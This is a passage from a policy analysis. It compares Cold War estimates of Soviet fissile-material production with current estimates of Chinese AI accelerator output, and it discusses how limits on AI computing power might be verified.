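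The size of the correction was also unclear at first. The interview summary puts the 500 tonnes at 30 to 40 percent of Russia's stock, which would make the total 1,250 to 1,670 tonnes. The reconstruction supports the lower end of that range.

### Whether the score can be settled

Bukharin wrote that the precise score of the atomic intelligence contest is unlikely ever to be established. The Soviet uranium totals support this view, because the accuracy of the 1961 estimate depends on which reconstruction one uses. If capacity grew steadily, as Bukharin assumed in his 1996 study, the Soviets would have made about 200 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium by mid-1961. The agencies' estimate of 76 tonnes would then have been far too low, and their forecast for 1966 would also have been too low.

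Podvig's version is much more believable for these early years because it follows the opening of individual buildings instead of assuming linear growth. The electricity evidence also supports it. At American efficiency, the power that US analysts found at Verkh-Neivinsk and estimated at Tomsk would have been enough for about 4 million SWU a year in 1961. To reach Bukharin's total, Angarsk would have needed to produce nearly as much as those two plants combined, two years before engineers finished installing its equipment.

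Podvig's total has also changed. Podvig (2008) put Soviet production at up to 1,400 tonnes, 12 percent more than the figure he published three years later. With a revision of that size, a forecast that was more than 50 percent too high would still be much too high, and the figures of the early 1990s would be even less accurate. But the revision could remove most of the difference between the estimate and the reconstruction for mid-1961 if the extra uranium came from the early years.

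Bukharin is therefore too pessimistic about the large errors. On any reading of the plant histories, the agencies forecast too much uranium in 1961 and missed the growth that followed. He is probably right about the small errors. Determining whether the agencies were 5 or 30 percent too high in mid-1961, or whether their plutonium figure was better than Diakov's, would require a Russian declaration of output by site and year. The US government could separately settle how good the secret estimates of the 1980s were by releasing them.

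## How Chinese AI accelerator output is estimated today

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI accelerators, does not publish how many it makes. Outside analysts estimate its output from the silicon wafers and memory it can obtain, or rely on unnamed industry sources. Their figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 812,000 accelerators, partly because the analysts do not all count the same thing.

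### From wafers to accelerators

A chip factory, or foundry, prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts it into processor dies, which do the calculations. Memory makers stack memory chips to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the dies quickly. A packaging plant then joins the dies and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM, for a total of 128 gigabytes.

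The number of finished accelerators in a year is

N = p × min(12 × W × D × Y / d, S / h, K),

where W is the number of wafers a month, D the number of dies on each wafer and Y the yield, meaning the share of dies that work. Each accelerator needs d dies and h memory stacks. S is the number of stacks available in the year, K is the number of accelerators the packaging plants can start, and p is the share that survives packaging. The scarcest of the three inputs sets the total.

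Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the capacity of SMIC, China's leading foundry, at 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Suppose 10,000 of these go to the 910C. Its dies measure about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, so about 80 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. The Japanese bank Mizuho estimated SMIC's yield at about 30 percent, as Wccftech reported. SMIC would then make

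10,000 × 12 × 80 × 0.30 = 2.88 million working dies,

enough for 1.44 million accelerators. With Epoch's assumption that 80 percent survive packaging, 1.15 million remain. The table varies the yield, first with unlimited memory and then with the 2 million stacks that Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, in 2026.

| Yield | Working dies | 910Cs with unlimited memory | 910Cs with 2 million stacks |
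|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.9 million | 0.77 million | 0.2 million |
| 30 percent | 2.9 million | 1.15 million | 0.2 million |
| 50 percent | 4.8 million | 1.9 million | 0.2 million |

When memory is this scarce, SMIC's yield of processor dies does not affect the number of finished accelerators, so a better estimate of that yield would not improve estimates of accelerator output.

Die size also affects yield, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially with area. A yield of 30 percent for a die of 665 square millimetres corresponds to about 48 percent for one of 400, roughly the size of the dies in Huawei's 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950. About 143 of these fit on a wafer. With enough memory, the same 10,000 wafers a month would make about 3.3 million accelerators instead of 1.15 million, although each 950 has less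 computing power than a 910C.

The formula can also expose mistakes in published figures. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies a month. Even with no defects, that many wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size. Millions of dies would be plausible as a year's output.

### Dies and memory from abroad

According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Its output in 2024 and 2025 therefore did not depend on Chinese factories. The House Select Committee on China (2025) similarly reports that TSMC produced nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. The committee also cites a teardown of the 910C by the analysis firm TechInsights, which found TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

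This stockpile could have supplied the dies for every Ascend accelerator made in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis's figures for those years imply that the finished accelerators contained about 2.0 million dies, which would have required 2.5 million if a fifth failed in packaging. SMIC also made dies in this period, but an analyst cannot work out how many from the number of accelerators Huawei shipped.

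Chinese companies also stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates, by Patel and colleagues' count, and the total from all suppliers reached 13 million.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million stacks of this memory left at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and had used about 7.6 million, including packaging losses. The 80 percent is a guess. At 70 percent, Huawei would have had enough left for only 150,000 910Cs, and at 90 percent, enough for 410,000.

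Smuggled memory is even harder to estimate. Epoch treated the unusually high revenue of two distributors allegedly involved in smuggling as sales of smuggled HBM, then converted that revenue to gigabytes at an assumed price of 15 dollars each. It calls the result highly speculative. Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output combines all these sources.

| Model | Source of memory | Accelerators in 2026 |
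|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** |

About a third of these accelerators use foreign HBM. That third provides more than two fifths of the total computing power, because a 910C is about 0.8 times as powerful as an Nvidia H100, the leading accelerator of 2022, and a 950 is only about half as powerful as an H100.

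### Estimates for 2025

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, gave Congress the lowest figure for 2025 in June of that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports shipment figures that the market research firm IDC published after the year ended. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* covers only high-end accelerators, and its total for 2025 can be calculated from the 136 percent growth it forecasts for 2026. Epoch AI has compared the estimates by banks and analysts and chosen its own best figure.

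| Estimate | Date | Output in 2025 | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | Huawei accelerators | Not published |
| Mizuho, in Wccftech | 2025 | Over 700,000 | Huawei accelerators | Not published |
| Bernstein, in Epoch AI | Not given | 700,000 | Huawei accelerators | Not published |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Huawei accelerators | Model of dies and memory |
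| IDC, in The Decoder | 2026 | 812,000 | Huawei accelerators | Shipment data |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 530,000 (450,000–620,000) | Huawei computing power in H100 equivalents | Synthesis of other estimates |
| IDC, in The Decoder | 2026 | 1.65 million | Accelerator cards, all Chinese vendors | Shipment data |
| DIGITIMES | 2026 | About 0.9 million | High-end accelerators, all Chinese vendors | Implied by forecast growth |

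Kessler's figure is about a quarter of the later ones. Epoch suggests that he may have counted only accelerators produced entirely in China, but this does not explain the gap well. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for well over a million accelerators, so a count based on Chinese dies should have been much higher than 200,000. A count that also required Chinese HBM should have been much lower, because CXMT had hardly shipped any. Either Kessler's department estimated SMIC's output to be far lower than Patel and colleagues did, or it was wrong about Huawei's total.

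The other estimates for Huawei are within 16 percent of one another in number of accelerators, but they differ more in computing power. Bernstein assumed equal numbers of the 910C and the older, weaker 910B, while SemiAnalysis thought that four fifths were 910Cs. Using Epoch's conversion, SemiAnalysis's estimate gives about 40 percent more computing power than Bernstein's, from only 15 percent more accelerators. Epoch largely adopted SemiAnalysis's numbers, so its figure is not independent support for them. IDC's shipment count is better evidence, although IDC may have relied on some of the same industry sources as the others.

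IDC's total for all Chinese vendors is almost twice the one implied by DIGITIMES. The narrower DIGITIMES definition of a high-end accelerator probably explains much of the difference. Subtracting IDC's Huawei figure of 812,000 from the DIGITIMES total would leave only about 90,000 for all other Chinese vendors, but Cambricon, a smaller designer, sold more than that alone. The DIGITIMES definition must therefore also exclude some Huawei products, or DIGITIMES must have a lower figure for Huawei.

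Cambricon is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, and its annual report is better evidence than any available for Huawei. The company produced 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI estimates from revenue that about 7,200 of the chips sold were small ones for other devices, which leaves about 110,000 accelerators. IDC's figure for Cambricon was 116,000. IDC also counted 265,000 shipped by T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, and 116,000 by Baidu's Kunlunxin.

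### Forecasts for 2026 and their revision

Forecasts for 2026 come from an even wider range of sources. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* carries a Bloomberg report from September 2025 on Huawei's plans. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, quotes insiders on the 950PR. In testimony to the Senate banking committee, Feith (2026) used an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, September 2026) summarises Epoch's new estimate.

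| Estimate | Date | Output in 2026 | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs with Chinese HBM | Memory model |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | Up to 1.6 million | Huawei dies | Unnamed sources |
| Bloomberg, cited by the House Select Committee on China | December 2025 | "A few million" | Capacity for 910Cs | Not published |
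| RTHK | March 2026 | About 750,000 | 950PRs | Two insiders |
| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | 2.12 million | High-end accelerators, all Chinese vendors | Not published |
| Institute for Progress, in Feith | June 2026 | 62,000–160,000 | Huawei computing power in Nvidia B300 equivalents | Not published |
| Somala and Bye | September 2026 | 1.5 million | Huawei accelerators | Memory model |
| Cambricon's target, in Epoch AI | Not given | 500,000 | Cambricon chips | Bloomberg report |

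Some of these figures are closer than they look because they use different units. Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 accelerators with two dies each, so mistaking dies for accelerators would double the estimate. A 950 has about 15 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, a 2025 chip, at the lowest precision that both support. The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch's estimate would therefore equal almost 160,000 B300s, the top of the Institute for Progress's range, before counting any 910Cs.

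The forecast of September 2025 changed most. Patel and colleagues thought that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer accelerators in 2026 than in 2025 because it was running out of foreign HBM. A year later Epoch estimated that output would nearly double. The two forecasts barely differ on Chinese HBM, which Epoch expects to be enough for about 240,000 accelerators. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which Huawei designed to work with slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei could use it because it aimed the 950PR at the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed.

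Epoch's estimate of 2026 accelerator output from Chinese HBM depends on two timing assumptions. Epoch treats published estimates of CXMT's capacity as year-end levels, and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. Together, these assumptions reduce the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Huawei's revenue gives a rough check on the total. Wu's *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026* reports that the company expects growth from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Dividing the 2025 revenue by IDC's shipments gives about $9,200 per accelerator, and at that price $12 billion would correspond to 1.3 million accelerators. This supports Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million reasonably well, but it is not independent evidence, because half of that estimate is Huawei's own reported plan for the 950PR and the revenue forecast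 presumably assumes the same shipments.

### Interests and track record

Many of these estimates come from people with a stake in the policy debate. Kessler was describing the effect of controls that his department enforces. Patel and colleagues sell research on the chip industry, and the article that contains their forecast also argues for tighter controls on memory. The forecast of "a few million" reportedly contributed to the White House's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator to China. The House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, opposed that decision and doubted that China could produce the 910C at scale.

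Huawei's interests are less clear, because a large production plan may reassure customers but may also encourage Washington to tighten controls. In June 2025 Chinese state media quoted Huawei's chief executive as saying that the United States was exaggerating Huawei's achievements. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company admitted in September 2026 that it could not meet demand.

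Estimates of this kind for American companies can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite data on data centres, that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 accelerators. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch's estimate for Nvidia, which publishes detailed revenue figures, was more accurate. Its model gave 2.5 million Blackwell-generation accelerators through October 2025, about 15 percent below the 3 million Nvidia announced.

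## Which errors of the Soviet estimates could recur for Chinese accelerators

Most of the causes of error in the Soviet estimates also exist for estimates of Chinese accelerator production, and one has already made a forecast inaccurate. Analysts estimate output from memory supplies, wafers and typical yields, and any of these can become misleading when Huawei changes its designs or suppliers. But analysts also have evidence that the Cold War agencies lacked, because companies sell accelerators and publish some of their accounts.

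### Measures tied to one technology

Electricity use was a good measure of Soviet enrichment until centrifuges replaced diffusion. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the closest equivalent for accelerators. In September 2025, the supply of HBM seemed to limit how many accelerators Huawei could make in 2026, but Huawei then designed the Ascend 950PR to work with slower memory. By Epoch AI's figures, an analyst who counted only HBM would miss half of Huawei's accelerators in 2026 and about 43 percent of their computing power. This error is far smaller than the one centrifuges caused, and analysts corrected it within a year. Huawei had to tell customers about the 950PR, while the Soviets could convert an enrichment plant in secret.

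Analysts could also misjudge a data centre's computing power from its electricity use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests converting energy use into an amount of computation, but warns that the result is coarse. The conversion depends on which chips the data centre contains. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation, so an analyst who assumed the older chips could underestimate a Rubin data centre's computing power by that factor. In China, the more likely mistake may be to assume that a data centre contains Ascend chips when it contains smuggled Nvidia chips.

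A change of technology can lead to overestimates as well as underestimates. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and expects to reach the Ascend line in 2030. A stack needs at least two working dies. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of the dies for a small phone chip work, about half of the two-die stacks will. At the same density of defects, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 1 percent of two-die stacks. An analyst who assumed that 12 percent of these large stacks would work would overestimate output about eightfold, though by much less if the factory tested its dies first and bonded only the good ones.

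Sales of foreign machines are a good measure of Chinese capacity only as long as Chinese factories need those machines. Besi, the leading maker of one type of machine for bonding dies, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026. If factories switch to it, Besi's sales to China could fall while Chinese capacity grows. The CIA lost a similar measure, its records of calcium from Bitterfeld, when the Soviets began to distil their own calcium.

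### Yield and hidden upgrades

A chip factory's yield, the share of its dies that work, is as hard to determine from outside as the efficiency of a Soviet diffusion plant was. Satellites can photograph the building and toolmakers know which machines they sold, but neither source reveals the yield.

Yield can also rise without new construction, as the power of Soviet reactors did. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, an increase of 78 percent. If yield rose from 30 to 50 percent over the same period, the number of working dies would almost triple. An analyst who followed only wafer capacity would miss about 60 percent of the growth in working dies.

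This would now make little difference to the number of finished accelerators, because memory is scarcer than dies. It could matter more from about 2028, by which time Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease. Epoch AI thinks SMIC's wafer output could then become the bottleneck if Huawei pairs more processing power with each gigabyte of memory.

Analysts could also miss a chip factory. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei is building its own factories, some of which are not under export controls. Measurements of krypton-85 in the air reflected production even at plutonium sites that US agencies had not listed, but chip-making releases no known equivalent. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, likewise finds no obvious counterpart in AI to the particles that can reveal uranium enrichment. If analysts missed a chip factory, they would probably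 miss its output too, unless the chips turned up in sales records or data centres.

### Costs that a state may accept

American experts wrongly thought in 1964 that nobody would choose centrifuges for large-scale production. Analysts could make a similar mistake about chips by assuming that a factory has to be profitable. A working die costs four times as much at a yield of 20 percent as at 80 percent, if each wafer costs the same. A commercial foundry would probably give up on a process with such a low yield, but a government that badly wanted the chips could keep paying for it.

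Epoch AI expects export controls on lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, to keep SMIC from going beyond the 5-nanometre class before the end of the decade. It also says SMIC could go further with its existing type of machine by printing each layer in more steps, at a higher cost and with lower throughput. An analyst who treats that cost as a firm limit may underestimate what SMIC can make.

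It would be equally wrong to assume that Huawei ignores costs, since it probably moved to smaller dies in 2026 to improve yield.

Epoch AI handled uncertainty about the cost of smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by calculating an extreme case. It supposed that in 2028 Huawei spent more than $40 billion to smuggle ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese factories, a scenario Epoch considers implausible. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million to roughly 11 million H100 equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power). That would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output, so Epoch's conclusion that Huawei will trail Nvidia does not depend on the cost of smuggling, although an estimate of China's total computing power would depend heavily on it.

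### Forecasts of growth

The 1961 estimate of Soviet uranium was about 20% too high for 1961 but 50% too high for 1966. Forecasts of Chinese accelerator output are probably also less reliable than estimates of current production.

In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, compared with about 1 million in 2028 using Chinese HBM. The scenario assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Epoch also cites estimates of 1.4 million wafers a month. With that figure and a 20 percent HBM share, the range would fall to 5.6–8.4 million.

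Some of the recent growth in Chinese accelerator production came from stockpiled foreign memory, which Epoch expects to run out in 2026. Extending that growth into later years could repeat the overestimate of 1961.

Huawei's plans can mislead analysts who read them as production figures. According to a report on the technology blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society, the company's projections for 2025 and 2026 included dies already in its inventory, as well as internal estimates of yield. An analyst who took the projections as new production could count some dies twice. Plans also change. Peddie reported that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of the training version of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, by three quarters of a year. The earlier launch does not necessarily mean higher output, because supply was still short.

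### Evidence the Cold War agencies lacked

US analysts could not buy a sample of Soviet plutonium, but outsiders can obtain an Ascend accelerator and take it apart, as TechInsights did when it found foreign dies and memory in the 910C. Suppliers and customers also leave records, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses to estimate the computing power available to China.

| Source of computing power | Median (million H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range |
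|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| **Total** | **2.8** | **1.8–4.8** |

The top of the range is only 1.4 times the bottom for legal purchases, which ChinaTalk can check against company filings, but seven times the bottom for smuggled chips. News of one alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents.

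A second ChinaTalk article independently estimated the total from what Chinese AI models need for training and use, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that the two figures could easily match by chance.

China publishes some totals, which the Soviet Union did not. According to a reader of the first article, a Chinese official speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 0.8 million H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit calculations, or 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit ones, so an analyst who assumed the wrong precision would be off by a factor of two.

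More than a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's total is outside China, and counts of Chinese production miss those chips. This problem has no real Soviet counterpart, because plutonium has to be inside a warhead to be used in it, while a company in Beijing can use chips in Malaysia remotely.

Analysts can also check chip counts against data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Adding up the capacity of all such sites would give a total that does not depend on factory yields. But a government could try to hide some sites. Wasil and colleagues mention underground data centres that pump their heat into a large body of water, much as the reactors at Krasnoyarsk-26 discharged theirs into the Yenisei.

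Errors about early years matter less for chips than for fissile material. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 198,000 A100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, which equal 62,000 H100s in computing power. If that figure is wrong by half, the total changes by about 1 percent. An error in the estimate of 1950 plutonium output, by contrast, carries over in full to the total. Ageing adds uncertainty to the chip total, because some chips burn out and ChinaTalk subtracts none of them.

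### A factor of two and a limit on computing power

Suppose an international agreement limits the AI chips in China to 4 million H100 equivalents. Leaving out remote access, ChinaTalk's medians add up to about 1.8 million. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output in 2026 at 880,000 a year. If output stays at that level, no other chips arrive and none wear out, China will reach the limit after

(4.0 − 1.8) / 0.88 = 2.5 years.

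The next table shows the effect if Huawei's true output is half or twice the estimate.

| True output per year (millions) | Stock after 2.5 years (millions) | Compared with the limit | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 2.9 | 28 percent below | 5 years |
| 0.88 | 4.0 | At the limit | 2.5 years |
| 1.76 | 6.2 | 55 percent above | 1.25 years |

If output were twice the estimate, China would pass the limit while outside analysts still put its stock at 2.9 million chips. By the time they noticed, China would be 2.2 million chips over the limit, which is more than all the chips now in the country. If output were half the estimate, analysts would accuse China of reaching the limit when it was still years away.

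An error of this size is plausible. Epoch's estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 1.8 times the number Amazon disclosed, and the common Western estimate of the Soviet uranium stock in the early 1990s was less than half the reconstructed total.

The uncertainty is greater if the estimate of the starting stock could also be wrong by a factor of two. Outside analysts could then be sure that China was within the limit of 4 million H100 equivalents only if their estimate was below 2 million, and sure of a violation only if it was above 8 million. Scientific American's standard for fissile material, 1 percent a year, would be 40,000 H100 equivalents under this limit, or about 80,000 Ascend 950s. That is roughly 5 percent of the accelerators Huawei makes in a year, and no published estimate of its output is that precise.

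### The debate over the nuclear analogy

Writers on AI agreements often draw on nuclear arms control, where verification is especially well developed, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. Baker makes a detailed case for the comparison. The strongest verification system in wide use for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty (non-proliferation, arms limitation and test bans) has had no known major failure. Nuclear material and AI chips both have civilian uses, and inspectors can keep accounts of both. Baker adds that the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated, which should make it easier to monitor.

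Baker's optimism depends on engineers finding affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' data, and on governments starting with a limited system that they could extend later.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. It argues that satellites and spying alone reveal only the broad outline of another country's activities. The Soviet case supports this view. US agencies found the main sites and often got the scale of production roughly right, but they were slow to recognise the centrifuges that later did most of the enrichment.

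Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts arms control as a source of methods but doubts that its strategic logic applies to AI. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted rough equality. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring. Daley also argues that better monitoring can help spies, because data that prove a training run stayed within a limit may also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt and leads the other side to demand more access.

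AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether chips are the right thing to count. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones, which the article attributes partly to better algorithms. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes from DeepSeek's rise that the United States and its allies lack a reliable way to track Chinese AI progress. With better algorithms, a country could stay within a limit on chips and still build the kind of system the limit was meant to prevent. Changes in warhead design weakened estimates of the Soviet arsenal in a similar way.

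These writers disagree partly because they have different plans in mind. Baker and Harack and colleagues consider agreements in which countries admit inspectors or install monitoring equipment. AI Frontiers criticises a deterrence proposal, in which each country watches its rival and sabotages any project that gets too far ahead. Under that plan, an overestimate could start a conflict and an underestimate could let the rival win. The Soviet errors count most heavily against this proposal because it relies so much on what outsiders can observe.

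Inspectors can miss sites too. Early nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker examines four countries where inspectors later investigated undeclared facilities, and in three of them the inspectors were prompted mainly by a tip from an intelligence agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes using intelligence to help find chips that bypass official supply chains. It also expects whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would probably sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI.

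*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tracking the hundreds or thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or chip-making. Chip engineers might be better sources on output than the German scientists were, because many engineers probably need to know the yield to do their jobs.

Even with good evidence, the parties to a limit on computing power would have to decide how large a violation they could risk missing. Governments faced a similar decision in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements.

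Requiring each country to declare its chips by site could reduce doubt about how many it has. Baker argues that even false declarations are useful, because a government has to invent details that inspectors can check. If China declared 200,000 accelerators at one data centre, inspectors could count them there without knowing SMIC's yield.
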